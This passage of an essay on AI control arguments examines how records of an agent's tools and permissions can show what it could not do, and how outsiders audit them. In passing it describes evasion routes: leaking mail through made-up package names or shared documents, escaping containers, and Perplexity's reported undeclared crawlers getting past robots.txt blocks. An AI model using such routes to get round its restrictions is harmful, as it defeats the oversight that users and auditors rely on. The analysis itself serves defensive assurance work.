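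A "control argument" is that the system cannot evade the restrictions placed on it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) also distinguishes a system that is incapable of serious harm, however people modify it, from one that is capable but restricted. An argument from a record of access is a control argument, and it can work for a very capable model.

### The argument, premise by premise

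Written out in full, the argument from a record looks like this:

1. The record lists every tool and permission the agent has.
2. It describes the configuration actually deployed.
3. It is current for the time in question.
4. Software enforces the restrictions.
5. No combination of the listed tools achieves the act.
6. Therefore, the agent has no route to the act.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If each independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 59%.

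### Is the list complete?

Tool descriptions are sometimes wrong even when nobody intends to mislead. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare 19,200 tool descriptions with the code behind them and found that 9.93% did not match. In the paper's illustration, a tool described as only looking up the weather also stores the city, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service.

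Only some of these mismatches undermine the argument from a record. Shi and colleagues count a tool as inconsistent if its description omits a function or effect, or lists a function the tool lacks. The argument requires only that the description include all of the tool's actual functions and effects. A tool that does less than its description says still meets this requirement. Such overclaiming was particularly common, so the share of descriptions that would undermine the argument is smaller than 9.93%.

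Agent skills are a harder case. These are folders of instructions and scripts that a user installs to extend an agent, and they are unrelated to the skills listed on an A2A card. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 agent skills from two marketplaces. A skill's author can list the tools it uses, but only 770 skills had such a list, and 59% of those lists understated what the skill could do. The list pre-approves tools but doesn't restrict the skill to them, and nothing checks it. The study relied largely on a language model's reading of the files, so individual judgements may be wrong, but the gap between the lists and what the skills could do is large.

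A developer can avoid much of this problem by recording limits as well as behaviour. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes an agent that investigates break-ins to cloud systems. It lists the cloud permissions each tool requires, and each tool runs under a separate role with only those permissions. If a tool's description left something out, the role would still limit the damage. Good evidence for the first premise would therefore include the agent's actual roles and credentials, exported from the system that issues them.

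The record would also include the tool definitions that the harness sends to the model. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) captured the first request from 1,886 releases of five coding agents by redirecting each one to a local server. The latest Claude Code request contained 20 tool definitions, which made up 77% of its text. A first request is better evidence than a product page, but it omits tools that load later.

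### Is it the deployed configuration?

A record of a product as shipped may not describe the product as a customer runs it. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. According to its documentation, Anthropic can also temporarily turn off auto mode from its servers, so a customer's settings do not fully determine how a session runs.

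One solution is to rely only on restrictions that users can't remove. According to the University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code, users cannot re-allow something that an administrator has blocked centrally. A record of that block would hold for every user it covers, whatever other settings they changed. Another solution is to describe the most permissive configuration available. If an agent with that configuration had no way to do something, a more restricted one didn't either. Otherwise, the best evidence is a copy of the settings from the deployment itself, including any that an administrator imposed.

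### How fast records go out of date

Agent software changes quickly. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) found that five open-source coding agents averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, and they show one update that installed itself without the user doing anything. But Paixão and colleagues found that the agent's instructions or tools changed in only 29% of the transitions between consecutive releases, and most of those changes were small.

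A few changes to the tool list were large. One Claude Code release replaced 18 tool definitions with a single tool for finding other tools on demand, and the next release restored them a day later. Someone who copied the list between those releases would have missed 18 tools that the agent could presumably still find by searching.

Anthropic's public changelog for Claude Code has 20 dated entries between 14 October and 10 November 2026. Most of the changes have little to do with access, but these four could each make a record wrong or show that it already was:

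| Date | Change | Record entry affected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October | Some MCP servers that an organisation's allowlist leaves out now load after an upgrade, unless the organisation also blocks them | "Loads only servers on the allowlist" |
| 3 November | Users get a warning if a new scheduled cloud task has connectors they did not ask for | "Scheduled tasks have only the connectors the user chose" |
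| 6 November | Two browser tools for listing and starting saved shortcuts are gone | "Can start saved browser shortcuts" |
| 9 November | Tool calls made by "mods", add-ons that Claude can write itself, no longer trigger approval requests, even where the user has set a rule to ask | "Asks before any action covered by an ask rule" |

At that rate, a record updated every three months would miss about a dozen such changes. Some changes are much bigger than these. Anthropic's *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026) lists auto mode, control of the computer's screen and a tool for Windows shell commands among one week's new features. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other apps on individual and team plans.

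The outside tools that an agent connects to also change. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) found that 51.1% of servers with more than one version in the public MCP registry had changed their description, software packages or network address. In 370 cases, the server's address had moved to a different host while its name stayed the same. Most of these moves were probably routine, but the protocol doesn't notify users who have already installed the server about them.

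Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found less change. Only 11.9% of registry entries changed within 30 days, and the most active 5% of servers produced 61% of the changes. The two studies are compatible because Kraishan's 51.1% excludes servers with only one version, and is equivalent to about 21% of the whole registry. A record of an agent's connections could therefore stay accurate for months if the agent used stable servers, but an outsider would need to know which servers those were.

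Neither study could detect changes to the tools themselves, because the registry doesn't store tool definitions. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly tested 59 tools from published MCP servers over eleven weeks, and seven began to respond differently although their version numbers were fixed. Different responses don't necessarily mean different access, but they show that a version number alone cannot establish that a tool is the same as before. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that approval given when a user installs a skill continues to apply after its contents change, so users may never get a chance to reconsider.

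An old record can still help an investigator work out what an agent could do on the day of an accident, if someone kept the record and it has a date and a version number. The changelog then shows what changed between the record and the accident.

Claims about the future need an explicit time limit. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an example safety case whose main claim covers one company's coding agent, and any updates to it, for three months. The developer has to argue that the updates will be safe too, or reassess the agent after each one. Some restrictions last longer than others. For example, an update cannot by itself give the agent a password that the customer never issued.

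### Does software enforce the restrictions?

An entry such as "does not delete files" may describe only an instruction to the agent, like the one that failed to stop Operator's purchase. In Claude Code, the software itself enforces permission rules, according to Anthropic's documentation. A rule that blocks a whole tool generally removes that tool from the model's view, while a narrower rule leaves the tool available but blocks calls that match the rule.

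Enforcement can still have gaps. The University of Vermont explains that Claude Code's permission rules govern its built-in tools for reading and editing files, while its sandbox governs shell commands and any programs they start. A rule against opening a password file with the reading tool may not stop a script from opening it, and the sandbox does not restrict the reading tool. A record that mentions only one of these protections therefore does not show that the agent cannot open a file by the other route.

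A capable model might also break through a barrier, as the incidents of 2026 showed. Clymer and colleagues require a control argument to show that the system is unable to evade its restrictions, using the same kind of red-team tests as an inability argument. A claim that an agent lacks the opportunity to do something therefore often depends on a narrower claim that it lacks an ability. For example, the model may be able to send email, but the argument assumes that it can't escape from its container.

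The best reply is to withhold access altogether, which leaves the agent fewer restrictions to break through. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that nobody can misuse a credential that the system never received, however capable the agent is. This is right as long as the agent can't find the credential somewhere else, such as in an old email. The strongest evidence that it can't would be a list of the credentials within its reach and logs of the software refusing forbidden calls on every path.

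### Could the tools combine?

The payroll example showed that harmless-looking tools can combine, and open-ended tools make the combinations impossible to list. Pandey and colleagues note that even an accurate list of a skill's tools cannot limit what the skill does through a shell.

The argument needs only an upper bound on the agent's reach, not a list of every combination. If the act lies outside that bound, the agent had no route to it through its tools; otherwise, the record does not settle whether the agent could have done it. The evidence must include the calculation of the bound and its assumptions so that others can look for a missing connection.

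People and other agents can also be part of a route. An agent that can't make payments could write "please pay this invoice" in a shared document, and a colleague might pay it. It is safer to claim that an agent could not have made a payment itself than that it could not have caused one.

### What silence shows

Many records don't mention a particular safeguard or tool. How much a reader can infer from the omission depends on how often developers would mention it if it existed.

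Suppose that 100 of 200 products run in a sandbox, and that developers never claim a sandbox that doesn't exist. If developers document their sandboxes 80% of the time, there will be no mention of a sandbox for 20 of the products that have one and all 100 that don't. A product with no documented sandbox then has a 20 in 120 chance of running in one, or about 17%. If developers document their sandboxes only 30% of the time, the chance is 70 in 170, or about 41%, not much lower than the 50% a reader would have assumed before checking.

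The prior chance that a product has a feature is *p*, and the share of developers who document the feature when their product has it is *d*. If a developer doesn't document the feature, the chance that the product has it is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). Silence rules the feature out only if *d* is 100%, so the AI Agent Index's "None found" is much weaker evidence that a feature is absent than its "None".

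The same formula applies to the tools that agent skills declare. Half of the skills that Pandey and colleagues examined showed evidence of being able to run shell commands, but only 770 of the 6,309 declared any tools. Even if all 770 were among the skills with shell access, about 43% of the rest would have it too, so a missing declaration is almost no evidence that a skill can't run commands.

If a record doesn't mention a feature, that is stronger evidence that the agent lacks it when the feature would help sell the product. A vendor whose assistant can send email will probably advertise it, but has less reason to mention a hidden interface like the one in Comet. A developer can remove the doubt by stating that its list of tools is complete. Any omission would then make the record false, and the developer could be held to its statement.

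### Two claims about the office assistant

Suppose someone logged in to the company's bank account one night, using a password from the mailbox of the office assistant's user. The assistant's record supports the claim that it did not log in itself. It could read the password, but its mail and document tools connect only to their own services, and its scripts can reach only the package repository. It therefore had no route to the bank, even with the user's approval. The claim still depends on the record being complete and accurate for that night, and on the assistant not having escaped its container. The claim also covers only the login itself, because the assistant could have copied the password into a shared document for someone else to find.

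The record does not support the claim that private mail could not have left the company without the user's approval. Sending mail requires that approval, and scripts have almost no network access, but a script could still leak a few words of a message to the package repository by putting them in a made-up package name. The assistant could also copy mail into a shared document that someone outside the company might be able to read. To support the claim, the developer would have to install the packages in advance and cut off the container's network access, and the record would have to show who can read each shared document.

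## How outsiders can check a record

Outsiders could try to check each premise of the argument from a record. They can read documents to learn what the developer has claimed, inspect the code to confirm that a safeguard exists, test the product to see what one copy of it does, and read logs to find out what an agent did on a particular day. Outsiders with private access to the developer can do all of this and also examine systems that are otherwise closed to them, but everyone else then has to trust whoever had the access.

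### Reading the documents

Anyone can catch errors by carefully reading what a developer has published. In the AI Agent Index's entry for Comet, for example, a reader could notice that an interface mentioned in the incidents field was missing from the action space field. A reader can also check whether a record has a date and a version number, whether two of the developer's documents agree, and whether the wording describes a permission or only an instruction.

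Documents also help an outsider decide what to investigate. In an appendix on monitoring internal use, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates asynchronous monitoring, which doesn't hold up the agent's work, from measures that block actions, such as sandboxes, reviews of code changes and blocking classifiers. An outsider asking what an internal agent could not have done should focus on the blocking measures, because an alert that arrives after an action doesn't prevent it.

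Outsiders can disprove a record by finding contradictions in it, but they can't confirm that a consistent record is true just by reading it. The OECD checks the Hiroshima reports for completeness and working links, which is an even weaker test.

### Inspecting the code

A reviewer with access to the source code can see whether software enforces an approval rule or the rule appears only in the model's instructions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of review to ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework. Three researchers graded each application on five attributes, including the actions it could take, its environment and when it consulted a person. They did not run the agents, so the method was cheap and safe.

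Eight of the ten applications got the highest grade for actions. Agreement between the raters was fairly good overall, at 0.64 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. For actions it was only 0.30, the lowest of the five categories. Cihon and colleagues say that developers can add their own tools or use a second framework alongside AutoGen, which complicates the review. The three raters were researchers with the full source code, and they still often disagreed about how much the agents could do, which is discouraging for access records.

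*AgentStripes*, by Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026), is a more elaborate scheme that also records how strong the evidence is. It places one released version of an agent on a scale from 0 to 7 "stripes". Assessors rate 40 capabilities, such as limiting how long a run can last, protecting passwords and holding consequential actions for approval. Each gets a rating from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong), and a separate grade for its evidence. For the office assistant's rule that sending mail waits for the user, the evidence might look like this:

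| Grade | Kind of evidence | Example for the office assistant | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | Could not be assessed | The relevant file is missing | 0 |
| E1 | Documentation | A help page describes the rule | 0.50 |
| E2 | Code or configuration | The code holds each message until the user approves | 0.70 |
| E3 | The developer's own runs, checked for integrity | Traces in which the harness held messages | 0.85 |
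| E4 | A published set of tests | Anyone can rerun the tests and get the same result | 0.95 |
| E5a | The assessor's sandbox | The assessor tries to make the assistant send without approval | 1.00 |
| E5b | Testing independent of both developer and assessor | A third party does the same | 1.00 |

A capability with rating *r* and evidence credit *e* earns (*r*/3) × *e*. An adequate approval rule (rated 2) found in the code earns 0.47, while a strong one (rated 3) that appears only in the documentation earns 0.50. A developer could therefore gain more by describing a strong safeguard than by building an adequate one. Naik and colleagues recognise this problem and also report the ratings and the evidence separately.

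The overall score is an average of these credits on a scale of 100, in which capabilities that could prevent serious harm count up to three times as much as minor ones. Every 12.5 points earns a stripe, but three "gates" can hold an agent lower:

- **Basics.** An agent stays at zero if, for example, nobody else can run it or its repository contains a live password.
- **Safety.** It stays at one if any of up to six important safeguards is less than adequate. These include approval for consequential actions and, for agents that run code, isolation.
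- **Demonstration.** It stays at two until actual runs have shown that the safety behaviours work.

Naik and colleagues applied the scheme to 30 public repositories of agents written in Python. They used only code and documentation, so the demonstration gate limited every agent to two stripes at most. Three language-model judges rated each agent from a selection of its files, and a program checked that their quotations appeared in those files. Eighteen agents received a level, 17 with one stripe and one with two. The safety gate was the usual obstacle, mostly because of weak isolation or missing approval for consequential actions.

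The scheme could only narrow the other 12 to two neighbouring levels. The judges saw a median of 11 files per agent, although the median agent had over 130. Whenever a gate rating was missing, the judges named material that was in the repository but not in their selection. The undecided results therefore reflect the assessment procedure, not the quality of the agents.

The choice of files also affected the levels that the judges did assign. When a new panel judged the same files, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same. In another comparison, of 22 agents, the panel was new and the files were different for most of the agents. Only 11 levels matched, which is no better than chance. Since changing the panel alone made little difference, the change in files was probably responsible for the mismatches. A developer who chose what the judges saw could influence the result without falsifying anything.

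Seven of the repositories were frameworks for building agents, and six of those failed the safety gate. Three of the six failed only because a safeguard they offered was off by default: approval in LangGraph, a step limit in Agno and sandboxed execution in OpenAI's kit. An outsider who inspects the code can see that a safeguard is off by default, but not whether a particular customer has switched it on.

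The scheme treats least privilege as an "emerging" practice, which counts only when it raises the score. An agent with far broader credentials than its task requires therefore loses no points. Naik and colleagues plan to count least privilege normally in the next version.

The levels are not yet validated. The scheme's developers ran the evaluation themselves, used judges from one family of models and no human raters, and revised the rules after seeing results. Under earlier rules, the same ratings would have given 26 agents one stripe and four agents two. The developers propose a follow-up study that would test, among other things, whether agents held back by the safety gate commit more violations under attack. Until someone runs that study, a list of the individual safeguards found and not found is more useful than the number of stripes.

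### Testing the product from outside

A customer can test the configuration they run, which is a big advantage over reading the developer's code. Suppose a customer doubts the record's claim that the office assistant's scripts can reach only the package repository. They could put a web page at an address nobody else knows, ask the assistant to fetch it with a script, and watch the page's server for a visit. A visit would disprove the claim, but the lack of one would be weaker evidence, because the script might have failed for another reason.

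Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites and sells tools for blocking bots, used a similar trick on Perplexity, the maker of Comet. Perplexity publishes the names and network addresses of its crawlers (programs that fetch web pages) so that website owners can recognise them. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) describes complaints from customers that Perplexity could still read their pages after they had blocked both of its declared crawlers.

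Cloudflare bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed. On each one, it used a robots.txt file to ask automated visitors to stay away and added rules that blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. Cloudflare then asked Perplexity about the sites and got detailed answers about their content. It reports that when a site blocked the declared crawler, requests came from addresses outside Perplexity's published range, sent by something posing as an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. When Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT, ChatGPT's crawler read the robots.txt file and stopped.

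Cloudflare estimates that Perplexity made 20 to 25 million declared requests a day and 3 to 6 million undeclared ones. If so, Perplexity left between 11% and 23% of its requests undeclared.

Perplexity disputed this, saying that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed to it traffic from BrowserBase, an outside browser service that Perplexity said it used only occasionally. It also argued that an assistant that fetches a page because a user has just asked about it is not a crawler, so the rules for crawlers should not apply.

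Perplexity's reply casts more doubt on Cloudflare's daily totals than on its experiment. Cloudflare identified the undeclared traffic using machine learning and network signals that outsiders can't examine, and a mistake there could have inflated the totals greatly. Cloudflare also had a commercial interest, because it had launched new controls on AI crawlers about a month earlier. But the test sites were new and unindexed, and Perplexity still described their contents, so a system that Perplexity ran or hired must have fetched the pages. Measurements can't settle whether a user's question entitles an assistant to ignore robots.txt, because that is a dispute about rules.

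Much of the dispute was about who had sent the requests. Signed web requests are meant to answer that question, and they work roughly as follows:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own website.
2. When the agent requests a page, the operator's software uses the private key to sign parts of the request, such as the name of the website and an expiry time.
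3. The website fetches the public key and checks that the signature matches.

Anyone can copy a crawler's name, but only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature. The signature's expiry time limits how long an eavesdropper could reuse a copied request. According to Cloudflare, ChatGPT Agent signs its requests using a proposed open standard called Web Bot Auth.

A signature proves who sent a request, but not what the agent was permitted to do. If a version of the office assistant with a browser placed an order at an online shop, the shop could confirm that the order came from the developer's system but could not tell whether the user had approved the purchase, whose credentials the assistant held or what else it could access. An agent that asks before every payment and one that never asks would produce equally valid signatures. The operator could add a signed statement such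 as "the user approved this", but the signature would prove only that the operator had made the statement.

A missing signature proves even less, because an agent's browser might sign every request while a script in its terminal signs none. A website's log of signed requests is therefore good evidence that an agent visited, but an agent that doesn't appear in the log may still have visited.

### Examining logs of runs

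Logs, unlike a list of permissions, can support the claim that an agent did not do something it could have done. After the night-time login to the company's bank account, an investigator could read every script the office assistant ran that night. If it ran none, what its scripts could reach would matter much less. Logs that include attempts the software refused can also help support the claim that the agent could not have done something.

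The main difficulty is that the developer or the customer usually produces the log and could edit it. Naik and colleagues count traces from a developer's own runs as evidence only if they meet three conditions. The developer must tie the traces to the exact version of the agent with digital fingerprints, which no longer match if anyone changes a file. The traces must also agree with the code, and the assessor reruns a random sample where possible. Traces that fail count only as documentation. Naik and colleagues accept that a developer could still reach four stripes with fabricated traces.

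They also specify what a convincing set of runs would contain. To test isolation, the assessor writes at least ten programs that the developer hasn't seen. The programs try to read the computer's secrets, write outside the agent's folder or open a network connection. Each program runs at least five times, and the isolation must stop every attempt.

Fifty failed attempts would still leave some doubt, because if the attempts were independent and each had a 6% chance of success, all fifty would fail about 5% of the time. But repeated attempts on a software barrier are hardly independent, since a barrier that stops a program once will probably stop the same program again. Ten more programs that tried different routes would be better evidence than fifty repeats of the first ten.

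Logs also differ in what they cover. The office assistant's harness records each tool call with its inputs and result, so an investigator could read a script and its output. If the script downloaded a package, the log might not include what the package's code did. A separate log of the container's network traffic would at least record where any data went.

The best logs for an outsider are often those kept by the services an agent connects to. If an assistant logs in to a user's bank account, for example, the bank records the time and network address, and the assistant's developer can't edit that record. Cloudflare's measurements had the same advantage because they came from the websites' side of the connection. However, these logs cover only the requests that reached the service, and an investigator has to know which services to check.

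### Private access to the developer

Outside evaluators sometimes see material that developers won't publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses the internal version of the August report. That section argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

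The public version omitted some examples that the reviewers could read, and those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers with only the public report would have overrated the monitoring and could not have discovered the error from the report itself.

The check was still fairly light, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report. They too were relying on a document, though a better one. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR says none of its conclusions changed. A right of veto still affects what readers can infer from published reviews in general, because they would never see reviews that a company blocked.

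Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team much deeper access, similar to an employee's. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in testing advanced models and to be independent, which includes holding no shares in the company they evaluate. Such an evaluator could check a claim about what an agent can access by comparing the record with the system that issues credentials and by watching the harness block a forbidden call.

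METR used high-level access for two documents in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

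Small differences in wording between public and private versions can also matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a public report in which Anthropic said its research had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. The two statements are consistent, but a reader of the public one would probably have guessed a lower number.

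Reports based on deeper access aren't always heavily redacted. Earlier in the year, METR assessed risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from redactions noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. A statement like that is valuable because it lets readers distinguish a conclusion they can follow from one they have to take on trust.

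Private review can also improve the public record. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of part of Anthropic's February risk report. In the updated review, METR accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text. Both versions included an appendix on how the two reviews differed, so readers could see what had changed during the exchange.

### Autonomy certificates

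Feng and colleagues propose an "autonomy certificate" that would turn private testing into a short public result. It would be a digital document that sets the highest autonomy level, from L1 to L5, at which an agent can operate with a particular model, prompts and tools in a particular environment. The issuer would be a third party, which could be a government body such as AISI, a non-profit such as METR, or a company.

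The developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which resembles a safety case and presents evidence that the agent operates at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The issuer would run its own private tests. If the agent passed, the issuer would grant the certificate. Otherwise, it would ask for a revised agent or a better case. Other developers and agents could read the certificate in the agent's metadata before deciding how to work with it.

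"No higher" is hard to establish because it covers everything the agent might do. An L4 agent that asks for approval before 500 test payments in a row might still make the next one without asking, unless software holds every payment until it is approved. The issuer would learn more by checking whether the agent has permission to pay without approval than by running another 500 tests.

The assisted evaluation wouldn't be enough either, because its result depends heavily on the agent's capability. To certify the agent's design, an issuer would need to check when the agent hands control to the user, even on tasks it could finish alone.

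According to Feng and colleagues, a new tool or environment could invalidate an agent's certificate. The developer would then repeat the procedure, perhaps in a shorter form for minor updates. Together, the release figures from Ben Sghaier and colleagues and from Paixão and colleagues suggest that even a slow-changing coding agent has a relevant change every two or three weeks. AgentStripes has an equally strict rule, under which a result applies to only one version and can't be reused after twelve months without a new assessment.

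Customers could also undermine a certificate by changing the approval settings, even without a new release. The issuer would therefore have to certify the most permissive settings or list the settings that an administrator must lock.

The most useful part of a certificate might be the attached specification, where the issuer would have to list the tools, prompts and environment it had tested. If the issuer published that list, outsiders would have an independently checked record of the agent's tools on a given date.

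### Publishing the evidence or auditing it privately

A certificate gives the public a result without the evidence behind it. Many proposals for private audits would do the same, which Ajeya Cotra argues isn't enough in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She writes that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify cleanly. She thinks the field first needs much more concrete evidence, and that outside investigators should publish as much of theirs as possible. Cotra has worked on METR's investigations but writes in a personal capacity.

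She gives three reasons. Companies could learn from each other's safety methods, which they find hard to share privately with competitors. Scientists outside the industry, who stand to gain much less than company staff from moving fast, could take part in setting standards. And readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

Anthropic argues for confidentiality because some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. It proposes giving evaluators deep access and having them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. An auditor who has promised confidentiality can also see information that no company would publish, such as the list of accounts an internal agent can use.

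Cotra accepts that complete openness is impossible. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods in an appendix but didn't include its prompts or code. She still thinks a careful reader could interpret the report's findings about as well as she can.

The more interpretation evidence needs, the more readers lose when it stays private. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence on research speed had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from it, so METR's verdict is a poor substitute for seeing the evidence. Many questions about access have clearer answers. Two competent auditors who test whether a container can connect to the internet should get the same result, so a reader loses little by not seeing their notes.

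This makes confidential audit better suited to checking access than to judging overall risk, but only when the questions about access are narrow. Cihon and colleagues' raters disagreed when they graded everything an agent could do. They would probably have agreed more often on whether an agent could open one particular file.

Companies also have a weaker commercial reason to keep access secret than to keep training methods secret. Details of a training method could help a competitor build a stronger model, but a description of how a company isolates its agents mostly helps competitors isolate theirs. Security is still a reason for secrecy, but mainly for exact names and addresses.

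An auditor could keep those details private and publish the rest. For the office assistant, the published part might give the version and date, the settings the auditor checked, the routes they tried and the result of each attempt. It would also list anything the developer declined to show them. A customer who doubted the audit could then repeat some of the attempts on their own copy.
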